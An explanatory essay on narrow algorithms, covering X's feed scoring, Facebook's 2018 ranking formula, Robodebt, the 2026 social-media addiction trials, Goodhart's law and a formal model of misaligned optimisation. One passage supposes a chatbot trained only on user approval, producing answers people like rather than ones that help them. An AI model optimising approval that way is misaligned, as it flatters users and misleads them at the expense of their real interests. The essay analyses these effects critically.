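# Narrow algorithms, their unintended social effects, and human autonomy

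## What a narrow algorithm optimises, and the argument about its effects

An algorithm is a procedure that turns inputs into outputs by definite steps. Many algorithms people meet every day do a single job. A navigation app looks for the quickest route, a pricing program looks for the price that brings in the most revenue, and a social media feed looks for posts its user will probably respond to. Each is designed to improve a number that measures only how well it does that job. Critics argue that when very many people rely on such systems, they produce social outcomes that nobody chose and reduce people's control over their own lives. Others answer that the systems mostly give people what they ask for, and that the harms are small, unproven or due to other causes.

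### Objective functions, proxies and recommender systems

The number is the algorithm's objective function, or score, which designers build or train the algorithm to raise or lower. For a route planner it might be predicted travel time. Choosing one is often awkward, because a computer can only work with what someone has measured, and what people care about may be hard to measure. Designers then settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, as an exam mark does for what a pupil has learnt. The same limit applies to a program's inputs. *The Ethics of Algorithms*, a 2021 research review by Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, gives the example of software that forecasts how patients will fare. The software uses vital signs and the past success rates of treatments, but it has no figure for a patient's will to live, which also affects recovery.

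A recommender system is software that predicts which items a user will respond to and ranks them accordingly. This differs slightly from the description by Tsamados and colleagues, who say such systems suggest what a user "may like". A platform cannot directly measure whether people like something in the ordinary sense, so it uses engagement as a proxy. Engagement consists of clicks, replies, viewing time and other behaviour the platform can record on the site, including taps on a "like" button.

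### One post through a feed

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published parts of its feed's code several times since 2023, so outsiders can follow the process in unusual detail. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a single post through the 2025 version. The post is a reply by a user who pays for a verification badge and whom the viewer does not follow. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. It drops duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old and posts the viewer has already seen, then looks up facts about the rest, including whether the author has the badge. A machine-learning model predicts how likely the viewer is to engage with each post in each of 15 ways. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get the post's base score. Under the default settings, the reply keeps about 56% of that score, because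 the code multiplies it by 0.75 for an author the viewer does not follow and by 0.75 again for a reply. More filters can then remove spam or violent material, and the system puts the remaining posts in the feed along with advertisements.

The scoring step is simple enough to do by hand. The following table uses invented numbers for an imaginary feed that predicts three things: a click (weight 1), a reply (weight 10) and viewing time (weight 0.02 per second).

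| Invented post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Viewing time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An angry post accusing a local café owner of fraud | 0.30 | 0.08 | 25 seconds | 0.30 + 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.60 |
| A council notice about new bus routes | 0.40 | 0.01 | 40 seconds | 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.80 = 1.30 |
| A cousin's holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.05 | 10 seconds | 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.90 |

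The angry post goes to the top. Suppose the reader spends half an hour arguing underneath it and regrets it the next morning, and that the accusation is false and the café loses customers. The score would still be 1.60, because each of its terms predicts what this reader will do when she sees the post. It doesn't include her regret the next day or the harm to the café owner, who may not even use the app. To include regret, the platform would first have to measure it. If it could then predict that she would regret the angry post with probability 0.6 and the bus notice with probability 0.05, and gave regret a weight of −1, the angry post's score would fall to 1.00 and the notice's to 1.25, so the notice would come first.

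A post's score depends on the weights as well as the predictions. If the weight of a reply is cut from 10 to 5, the angry post scores 1.20 and the notice 1.25, even though the predictions about the reader stay the same. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes predicting reactions, which is a forecasting task, from deciding what each reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. It also points out that in a weighted sum any reaction can replace any other at a fixed rate, so a post with few predicted replies can make up the difference in likes.

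X has changed how much it weights different responses more than once. In the 2023 code, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X reduced the weight of a reply to 5. When Li and Gao applied the new weights in their reconstruction of the feed, the new order of posts had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old order, where 1 would mean no change. A new weight can swap two posts with close scores, as in the invented example, while leaving the feed as a whole much the same.

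The real sum has more terms than the invented one, with fifteen predictions listed in the notes to X's code of May 2026 (X, 2026). Eleven concern reactions such as liking, replying, sharing, clicking, lingering on the post and following the author. The other four lower the score, and they predict whether the viewer will mark the post "not interested", mute the author, block the author or report the post. By August the model was making about sixty predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code released that month. Each predicted second of viewing then had a weight of 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds added as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

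The algorithm therefore does take a reader's displeasure into account. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 code because it meant that users could improve their feeds by teaching the system what they did not want. Negative feedback still has a high weight. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's thread about a later release, gives weights of −55.72 for a predicted "not interested" and 0.708 for a predicted like, which had taken effect by December 2026. But displeasure counts only when it takes the form of a tap, so a reader who has regrets the next day and taps nothing adds nothing to the sum. She may report a post for somebody else's sake, but the score includes only a prediction that she will report it, with no estimate of the harm to the other person.

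X also applies rules outside the sum. If an author already has a post under consideration, one rule reduces the scores of that author's further posts, down to a quarter of their original value. The visibility filters remove posts on grounds that have little to do with engagement. Outsiders cannot fully describe the feed from what X has published. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which the live code of 2025 depends on something X did not release, including the set of 30 ranking weights, which all appear in the public files as 0.0.

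### Narrow ability and narrow score

A narrow algorithm is a system that its makers built for one task and judge only by its score on that task. Both its ability and its score are narrow, but a system can have either limit without the other. A program that can only play checkers has a narrow ability. A system has a narrow score if its designers guide improvements by a number that measures only the task and ignores the wider effects of the system's outputs. Improving such a number is inward optimisation.

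An algorithm can have broad abilities but be trained on a narrow score. A general chatbot, for example, can draft a lease, find the fault in a computer program and talk with someone about a bereavement. If its developer trained it only on user approval, people would rate its answers or pick the better of two, and the training would make answers of the preferred kind more likely. The score would depend on whether people approved of an answer when they read it, not on whether the lease later protected the tenant or how the conversation affected the rest of the bereaved family. This case is simplified, because developers usually combine approval with other training signals. An algorithm can also have a broader score and a narrow ability. A route planner whose score includes a penalty for sending traffic past schools can still only plan routes.

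X has improved its predictions, which eased one limit, but the other limit, its narrow score, remains. In 2023 its predictions came from a neural network designed for ranking. The 2026 system uses a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which X adapted from the published code of Grok-1, a language model made by its sister company xAI. Li and Gao note that X kept the additive score. The arguments about social harm and autonomy concern narrow scores, so they would apply to a very capable system as much as to a simple one.

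### From Wiener's bottle factory to the ethics of algorithms

The worry is older than recommender systems. The sociologist Robert Merton set out general causes of unforeseen effects a generation before the mathematician Norbert Wiener applied a related idea to machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener started from game-playing programs. The simplest kind gives numerical weights to pieces won or lost, mobility and similar factors, totals them for each legal move and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews the record of earlier games and adjusts the weights to fit the games that ended in a win. Wiener reported that such programs could outplay the person who had programmed them at checkers after 10 to 20 hours.

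Wiener worried that designers and operators lose track of how a program of this kind reaches its conclusions. They may then fail to foresee "undesired consequences outside the frame of the strategy of the game" in time to intervene. He imagined a bottle factory run by a program that maximises production. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that the machines should have stopped six months earlier. In another example, a machine trained on war games wins on points under the rules of the game, but the country that relied on it does not survive. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

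Wiener's argument only partly fits a modern feed, because he was thinking chiefly of machines too fast for anyone to stop, and X's staff can change a weight whenever they like. According to Mick's record, the weight on "not interested" changed four times between August and December 2026. Wiener's comparison with ataxia is closer to the case of the feed. Patients with ataxia have working muscles but cannot tell where their limbs are, and so cannot stand. Operators may likewise have every means of correcting a system but lack the information they would need to know when to do so. The factory owner finds out about his mistake because it ruins him, but the café owner in the invented example is outside the transaction, so the café's losses do not appear in the platform's accounts. Economists call such a loss an externality.

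The standard classification of concerns about algorithms in academic ethics comes from *The ethics of algorithms* (Mittelstadt et al., 2016). The paper starts from the observation that people increasingly delegate choices to algorithms, which then mediate much of their social and economic life. It sorts the resulting concerns into six kinds. Three are about evidence, which can be inconclusive, inscrutable or misguided. The fourth is about unfair outcomes, and the fifth is about the difficulty of tracing who is responsible. The arguments examined here belong to the sixth, "transformative effects", which covers the ways algorithms change people's lives and surroundings even when no single output is wrong or unfair.

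In their update of the map, Tsamados and colleagues treat transformative effects as a problem for autonomy and privacy. They trace the limits on users' autonomy to three sources: learning algorithms are everywhere and actively inform people's choices, users understand them poorly, and users have no power to appeal against their outputs. Clearer explanations and a right of appeal might address the last two without changing the score the algorithm optimises, so the argument from narrow scores relies mainly on the first. Tsamados and colleagues also quote a 2018 warning about AI's "relentless nudging, even if unintentional".

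### The social argument and the autonomy argument

The claims about society can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

- **P1.** The algorithm picks its outputs by a score defined on its task alone.
- **P2.** The outputs affect people and institutions in ways that the score omits.
- **P3.** Pushing the score up tends to harm what it omits.
- **P4.** So wide use of such algorithms brings about social outcomes that nobody chose.

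P1 is a claim about how systems work, and one can check it against code and company documents where these exist. Rules outside the score, such as X's filters, affect how far it holds. No score covers everything, so P2 is easy to satisfy unless it is limited to effects that matter. The argument depends mostly on P3. Something that the score omits can improve along with the score, stay the same or get worse. A passenger who clicks on the notice about new bus routes may also catch the right bus, so that engagement and benefit rise together. P3 is the claim that omitted things generally tend to get worse, and it needs a reason or a body of evidence behind it. The step to P4 adds scale, because effects too slight to notice in one person's feed or on one driver's route might change a town or an election when they reach millions of people. "Nobody chose" is a weaker claim than "nobody foresaw",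 because a company can foresee an effect without aiming at it.

The other argument is about individual autonomy, which here means a person's capacity to govern their life by their own values and reasons. Philosophers disagree about exactly what this requires.

- **A1.** Autonomy requires options, attention and values that are one's own.
- **A2.** Algorithms in daily use shape all three.
- **A3.** They do so without regard to the person's own reasons.
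- **A4.** So they can reduce autonomy though nobody intends it.

A1 is a philosophical claim and A2 an empirical one. A2 is also three separate claims, since a feed plainly affects which posts a person can choose from, but an effect on what the person values is much harder to establish. A3 depends on the kind of data these systems use. If a man who enjoys betting and a man who is trying to give it up both click on the same casino advertisement, a system that predicts clicks has the same evidence about each of them, and that evidence doesn't include the second man's resolution to quit. A4 is only the modest claim that a loss of autonomy can come about in this way, which leaves open how often it does and how serious it is.

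Someone could accept the argument about social effects and reject the one about autonomy, or the reverse. When a navigation app sends a stream of cars down a quiet street, the residents have to live with the noise, but each driver gets the quickest way home, as he wanted. A person who keeps scrolling on an evening she had meant to spend on something else may have lost some control over her life, even if her town is no worse off.

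## What makes a consequence unintended, and who answers for it

The social argument concludes that narrow algorithms can lead to outcomes that "nobody chose". Whether that excuses anyone depends on what the people in charge knew, and when. A company that could not have foreseen a harm has a better excuse than one whose own staff measured the harm and reported it.

### Merton's five causes

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), Robert Merton asked why deliberate actions so often have effects that the people acting did not foresee. One of the five causes he gave is ignorance. People act on incomplete knowledge, partly because finding out more takes time and effort that they need for other things. Another is error, and his main example is habit, when someone repeats what worked before without noticing that circumstances have changed. A third is what Merton called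 the "imperious immediacy of interest", when someone wants the immediate result so badly that they don't consider what else their action will do. Basic values can also keep people from considering other effects, if they feel bound to act in a certain way whatever follows. Merton's example, from Max Weber, was the Protestants who worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty, and so built up the wealth that later eroded their frugality.

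Finally, a public prediction can change what it predicts. Marx forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer, and Merton suggested that the spread of this forecast helped workers organise, which slowed the process. Merton later coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for predictions that make themselves come true. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a column about much-cited publications, he described these prophecies as a special type of unanticipated consequence.

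Merton was writing about people, who have purposes and choose between courses of action. A ranking model has no expectations, so strictly speaking all five causes apply to the people who build and run it. Some of the causes still have close counterparts in how such systems work, and the closest is the immediacy of interest. A person focused on an immediate interest could still stop and think about the café owner in the invented example, but the feed cannot, and its score will leave out his losses until somebody changes how it is calculated.

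Habit is a source of unintended consequences in algorithms too. A model trained on last year's clicks will keep making last year's predictions until its developers retrain it, even if its users have changed. Predictions can also alter what they predict, though the mechanism differs from the one Merton described. In his example, workers had to hear Marx's forecast before they could react to it. A feed uses its forecast to choose which post to show, and the viewer never learns what the forecast was.

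Ignorance fits an algorithm less well. The score has no figure for the café's losses because somebody chose what to measure. Only people have basic values. In a 2016 memo to Facebook staff, the executive Andrew Bosworth wrote that anything that helped the company connect more people was good, even if someone died in a terrorist attack planned with its tools. When BuzzFeed News published the memo in 2018, Bosworth said he had written it to provoke debate and had never agreed with it. An engineer who did agree with it would have had no reason to ask about side effects.

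### Effects that people foresee and do not want

The word "unintended" covers consequences that people foresee as well as the unanticipated ones Merton wrote about. *Unintended but not unanticipated consequences* (2015), by the political scientist Frank de Zwart, argues that social scientists gradually replaced Merton's "unanticipated" with "unintended" and came to treat the two as synonyms. De Zwart illustrates the difference with a drug's side effects. A doctor may prescribe a drug knowing that it will make some patients sick. The sickness is unintended because it isn't her reason for prescribing the drug, but she expects it and has decided that the benefit is worth it.

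De Zwart's table classifies effects by whether the people acting intended them and whether they anticipated them. An effect that is both intended and anticipated is the purpose of the action, like a patient's recovery. An effect that is neither is the kind of surprise Merton wrote about, like an allergic reaction that no doctor had seen before. An effect can also be anticipated but unintended, like the sickness a doctor expects a treatment to cause. The fourth combination, intended but not anticipated, is empty because nobody can aim at a result they have not thought of.

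De Zwart complains that the loose use of "unintended" hides foreseen harms among unforeseen ones. When a minister or a company calls a harm an unintended consequence, most listeners assume nobody foresaw it. If somebody did foresee it, then somebody also decided to accept it and could be asked why.

An effect can also go from unforeseeable to foreseeable while the action stays the same. Once doctors have reported the allergic reaction, the next doctor to prescribe the drug can no longer say that it was unforeseeable. This matters for algorithms because they run continuously and their operators keep collecting data on them. A harm that surprises operators at launch may be one they knowingly accept two years later.

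### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly among friends and family, over passive viewing of videos and news. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. Facebook needed a proxy for meaningful interaction to rank posts this way, and it used a points formula. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of *The Wall Street Journal* described the formula in September 2021, using internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty, with adjustments for how close the two people interacting were.

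People write long comments both when they are moved and when they are furious. According to the same documents, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because the new formula rewarded it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. The researchers wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content, which is also de Zwart's example. Some of this evidence comes from what parties and publishers told Facebook about their own behaviour, and they had an interest in blaming the formula. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, which is true but does not tell us whether the formula changed what parties posted.

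Little in the reporting suggests that anyone at Facebook expected this in January 2018, so "unanticipated" seems a fair description of the launch. The word does not fit what happened later. By 2019 staff had proposed removing a part of the formula that promoted posts likely to be reshared many times. Facebook removed it for civic and health content in the spring of 2020. According to an internal message from that April, Zuckerberg would not support a wider change if it meant a material loss in the interactions score. From then on, whatever harm the formula did to other kinds of content was still unintended, but the company had weighed that harm against the interactions score and chosen to protect the score.

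### Robodebt and the warnings it ignored

Robodebt, as it is popularly known, was a scheme by which the Australian government tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits from 2015. Lindebaum, Glaser and colleagues describe it in MIT Sloan Management Review. The government had long compared the income people reported with tax office records, and employees had investigated any discrepancy. The new system treated every discrepancy as an overpayment. It sent a letter demanding repayment, left the recipient to disprove the debt, and passed the case to a debt collector if the recipient didn't reply. Some people had to account for benefits from seven years earlier. By 2019 the scheme had identified more than 734,000 supposed overpayments worth 2 billion Australian dollars.

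Many of these debts were calculated by averaging annual income across fortnights. Suppose a student earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her 26,000 dollars over 26 fortnights gives 1,000 dollars for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system would therefore treat 13,000 dollars as undeclared income. Robodebt is relevant because its single goal was to recover money, and a false debt that someone paid counted towards that goal as much as a real one. It is not evidence about machine learning, since it did not search for patterns or learn from data.

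Harming honest claimants was not the scheme's purpose, so under de Zwart's definition the harm was an unintended consequence. But Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission into Robodebt, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found in 2023 that officials had received warnings from the start. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet left this out. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts that rested on averages, and the government did not appeal, so no higher court examined the question. A law firm gave similar advice in 2018, and officials left it in draft. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019.

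The people who knew most about the problem at Facebook and in the Australian government were researchers and lawyers, and neither group could change the system. This complicates any statement about what an organisation "knew", and it means an executive can sincerely say that a harm surprised him even though a report within the organisation had already described it.

### What the 2026 trials established about knowledge

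Merton noted that intentions are hard to establish afterwards, and gave the example of a rider who falls off his horse and says he was simply dismounting. A company facing a lawsuit has the opposite motive, and will prefer to say that it didn't intend the effect. The 2026 trials over addictive design were unusually informative about intent because lawyers could show juries internal documents.

In Los Angeles, Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube since she was 6, argued that the design of YouTube and Instagram had addicted her and worsened her mental health. On 25 March, a jury awarded her $6 million in damages from Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Instagram. *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (Michigan Public, 2026) quotes one of the documents the jurors saw: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." The defence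 pointed to abuse at home recorded in her medical files, but the jury had to decide only whether her compulsive use was a substantial factor in her troubles. *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages* (Schulze and Leib, 2026) reports that ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question about negligence and failure to warn.

The jury also decided that both companies had acted with malice, Fortune (2026) reported. In California, malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so a jury can find it without intent to harm if the harm was a side effect that the defendant knew about and accepted. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies then appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*,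 2026).

New Mexico has produced the most detailed findings. In March, a jury there found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set a penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. After a second phase without a jury, the judge ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a public nuisance. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) reviews what Meta's staff had written. In a 2018 report, they described autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". In a May 2020 presentation, they explained that teenagers are very vulnerable to novelty and reward because the part of the brain responsible for judgment and foresight is still maturing. In another, from August 2022, they reported that 7.4% of Instagram's teenage users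 were on the app at hours when it was probably reducing their sleep.

Lost sleep is hard to place in de Zwart's table. Meta did not want tired teenagers, but an hour that a teenager spends on Instagram at two in the morning is both engagement the company was trying to increase and an hour of lost sleep. It is therefore not obvious that the engagement is the aim and the lost sleep merely a side effect.

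Instagram's account recommendations are a clearer example of a foreseen side effect. In June 2019 an internal study found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. Nobody at Meta wanted to introduce children to predators. The system was built to find accounts that a user would respond to, and it scored an interest in children like any other interest. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director, testified that the product is very good at matching people with whatever interests them, including when a user is looking for little girls. Meta's staff may not have expected this effect before the study, but afterward they had a figure for it.

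The judge concluded that Meta "knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. The judge also found that the platforms are valuable to many people and that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X share responsibility for the harm.

The ruling's finding that social media has worsened teenagers' mental health in New Mexico relies heavily on the state's expert witnesses. Meta maintains that teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app. The documents are stronger evidence of what Meta's staff knew than of how much harm its products did.

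Tennessee's case against Meta, which a Nashville jury heard over the summer, ended without a verdict, but some of the testimony bears on intention. Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told* reports that Instagram's top data scientist said the company wanted more "sessions" by teenagers, not more time in the app, but admitted that their time had been rising. If that is accurate, the extra time was an unintended effect that Meta was tracking. Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told* reports that a safety executive accepted that addiction may occur but saw no evidence so far of anything beyond "problematic use".

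The trial was close to its end when Meta settled with 47 states on 26 August (Friedman, 2026, *Tennessee to receive $750M of $17B Facebook, Instagram settlement*). The deal also cut short a federal trial in Oakland that had begun a week earlier, before Zuckerberg could testify (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, told NewsChannel 5 that many documents showed Meta knew about the damage to children. That is one side's description of the evidence, and because of the settlement, no jury will rule on it. New Mexico is not on Meta's list of the jurisdictions that joined.

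### Whether the fault lies with business incentives

Someone could accept all of this and still conclude that algorithms are irrelevant. An advertising company earns more when people stay longer, so it will use whatever tools it has to keep them there, and newspapers printed lurid headlines long before machine learning existed. Endless scrolling, autoplay and visible like counts, which featured heavily in the trials, don't require prediction. If Meta replaced its ranking model with a chronological list of posts but kept its advertising business, its staff would still have good reason to send more notifications.

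The settlement supports this view. In its announcement, Meta (2026) put the payment at about $18 billion over ten years, which averages less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion per year. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. Meta's own rules also depend on its rivals. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram. If the other companies join, the limit falls to one hour per app and the overnight block grows from six hours to nine. Meta says this is because teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. According to an analysis from AEI, a Washington think tank, similar changes by Google and TikTok would also reduce the competitive disadvantage Meta might suffer from acting alone. A company in this position could understand the harm and still hesitate to change its score.

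Incentives explain why companies choose engagement as a score and are slow to give it up, but they explain much less well which harms follow. Recommending children to groomers brings lawsuits and frightens advertisers, so no plan to make money would include it. When Facebook introduced its 2018 formula, it publicly forecast that people would spend less time on the site. There is reason to doubt that forecast, since Hagey and Horwitz reported that falling user interaction had worried the company. But increasing interaction did not require making politics angrier, which resulted from how the formula measured interaction.

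Meta's witnesses have argued that its incentives favour safety. The executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm testified in Nashville that protecting children also protects the company's bottom line, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. Zuckerberg asked the Los Angeles jury why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. If they are right, Meta had a commercial reason to prevent these harms, and the failure needs another explanation. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, offered a partial explanation in New Mexico. He found that Meta commonly judged changes by very short experiments and could have measured long-run value instead. A company can want satisfied users and still miss their regrets if its tests end too soon. Economists have modelled a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare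 and which goes wrong in much this way.

The objection is right about blame, because people choose a score and can replace it, but the score still matters. Robodebt had no shareholders, and a charity that ranked posts by predicted replies would put the angry post about the café at the top, just as Meta would.

### What responsibility for side effects requires

The doctor in de Zwart's example is not at fault just because her patient feels sick. She has a good reason to prescribe the drug, knows of no gentler one that works as well, and has told the patient what to expect. Her case is also easier than most, because the patient who suffers the side effect also gets the benefit and can refuse the drug. The café owner gets nothing from the feed and has no say in it. An operator who harms outsiders needs a stronger justification than one whose customers accept a risk for their own benefit.

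American courts have a rough formula for deciding when a foreseeable risk calls for precautions. Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a person is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a change to a feed would cost its owner $2 million in advertising, and that without the change each of a million teenagers runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of a harm worth $50,000. The expected loss is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × $50,000, or $5 million, so the owner should make the change. A designer who thought about one user at a time would probably dismiss the risk because it is so small for each teenager. The formula is no help with harms that nobody can price, and it makes no distinction between a loss to a bystander and a loss to a customer.

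It also requires someone to estimate P, which takes investigation. Merton allowed that people cannot investigate everything before they act. That excuse is reasonable for a shopkeeper but weak for a company that runs experiments on millions of users every week. Companies should be held responsible for what a careful operator would have discovered, not only for what they actually knew. Much of the evidence against Meta came from its own research, so if only actual knowledge counted, its competitors would be safest doing no research. Duty-of-care laws build on an idea similar to the careful-operator standard. Some philosophers go further and hold that careless influence can be manipulative even if nobody intends to manipulate.

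Once warned, the operator has to decide what to do and be able to give reasons. Narayanan told the New Mexico court that Meta could give safety and well-being more weight in its ranking, or ask users more often what they value. Meta might have good reasons to reject either change, but the fact that it didn't intend the harm isn't one of them. The operator must also be honest with the people affected about the risk. Meta publishes reports on how often posts break its rules, but the First Judicial District Court found these insufficient, partly because they measure what Meta's own systems detect.

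The August settlement partly addresses this problem. Meta must share data from consenting users with an independent research foundation, and an outside auditor will report to the states every year for five years. The auditor will check whether Meta complies with the agreement, so a harm the agreement does not mention could still go unnoticed.

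## Scores that leave out what matters

Facebook's 2018 formula looks like an example of P3, the premise that pushing a score up tends to harm whatever it omits, but a few examples cannot establish a tendency. Mathematical models give a reason to expect such harm under certain conditions, and researchers have used hospital records to measure both a score and what it left out.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. He was discussing monetary policy, but people now apply the idea much more widely as Goodhart's law, usually taking it to mean that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. If inspectors judge a school by its exam marks, for instance, teachers have a reason to drill past papers and drop anything the exam does not cover, so marks can rise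 while pupils learn less.

The law is a rule of thumb that doesn't settle whether the pupils end up worse off. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) separate the possibilities mathematically. They treat a measure as the sum of the real goal and an error, and ask what happens to the goal as someone selects for ever higher values of the measure. Suppose an exam mark is the sum of knowledge and luck, which are independent and follow bell curves, and knowledge has twice the variance of luck. Among pupils with extremely high marks, knowledge then accounts for about two-thirds of the margin above the average. In this outcome, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, a university that keeps raising its entry mark will keep getting more knowledgeable students, even though marks become less and less useful for judging which of the admitted students knows most.

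The outcome is much worse if errors are occasionally enormous and the goal rarely takes extreme values, because the highest scores then consist almost entirely of error. In one of their examples, large errors tend to come with low values of the goal, so the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly reports that, across several kinds of distribution, optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as extreme errors become more common. Majka and El-Mhamdi add that researchers still need to find out how often real measures behave like this. For now, Goodhart's law supports P3 for some measures but not others.

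### What happens to the attributes a score omits

A score can also do harm by leaving things out, even if it measures everything else perfectly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each, but designers give a system a score that covers only J of them. The attributes compete for a limited resource, such as money or attention, and each has a minimum below which it cannot fall. The system changes the world step by step, raising its score as far as the resource limit allows.

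By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly without reducing the score and use the freed resources to raise one that counts toward the score. The score would then go up, so the process could not have finished. This may not be a bad result for the person, since the minimum might be tolerable and the gains elsewhere large.

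Theorem 2 gives the condition for unlimited harm, which means that optimising any incomplete score the designers choose will eventually leave the person below any given level of total value u, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens if and only if, for every u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a result that is either impossible or bad.

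1. Consider all the possible states worth at least u. Because they form a compact set, one of them has the highest score.
2. Starting from that state, lower an omitted attribute a little and spend the savings on an attribute in the score. This is possible if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough.
3. The new state has a higher score than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u.
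4. A system that maximises the score will reach a score at least this high, and so it too must end in a state worth less than u.

A delivery company's scheduling program might score speed but not drivers' rest. Suppose the first extra point of speed reduces rest by half a point, and each further point reduces it by twice as much as the one before. After two points of speed, the company and its drivers are half a point better off in total. After five points they are 10.5 points worse off, and after ten they are 501.5 points worse off. If rest could fall by only 3.5 points, the program would have to stop after three points of speed, leaving them half a point worse off in total. If every point of speed reduced rest by just half a point, total value would keep rising until no rest was left. The compactness condition would fail, and the theorem would not apply.

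### A feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a feed whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. The designer can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, and includes only those two in the score.

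If all four attributes start at 5, their total value is 20, the most the limit allows, so raising the score can only lower total value. If no attribute can fall below 0, maximizing the score raises it from 10 to about 14.1 and reduces total value from 20 to about 14.1.

The paper's example feed instead starts with posts in chronological or random order, when diversity and well-being are high and revenue is low. The following table uses invented starting values of 1 and 7 to show what happens.

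| Revenue and engagement quality | Diversity and well-being | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 3 each | 6.4 each | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimizing the partial score raises total value, because the feed was earning very little and a small loss of diversity brings a large gain in revenue. A company that ran a trial at this stage would see the score and the total rise together, and might reasonably conclude that the score was a good guide. By the end, raising the score by the last 0.14 points lowers total value by nearly 1.9 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same rise and fall, and find that total value eventually drops below its starting level whichever pair of attributes the designer puts in the score.

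The loss here is fairly small, about 12% of the starting value, because nothing can fall below 0. The unlimited harm in Theorem 2 requires that something outside the score can go very badly wrong.

### When a partial score does good

The model assumes that attributes compete, but many real systems have slack. If the feed started at 3 each, the squares would add up to only 36. The system could raise revenue and engagement quality to 6.4 each without changing diversity or well-being, and total value would go from 12 to 18.8. Better prediction might do this by replacing posts that nobody wanted with posts that somebody does. P3 therefore becomes more plausible as a system has less waste left to remove.

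Both theorems also concern optimisation carried to its limit. In the table, a system that stopped at any point before reaching 7 each would leave everyone better off than at the start. Companies stop short of the limit because their models are imperfect and they apply rules outside the score, as X does with its filters. A more capable system with the same score would get closer to the limit.

In practice, the most important assumption may be that the score stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value it adds per unit of the shared resource it uses. In the feed example this is 1/(2s), where s is the attribute's current level. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality but only about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designer has chosen the right pair to improve. They prove that if the score covers the most sensitive attributes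 and the system wastes nothing, small steps will increase total value. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop.

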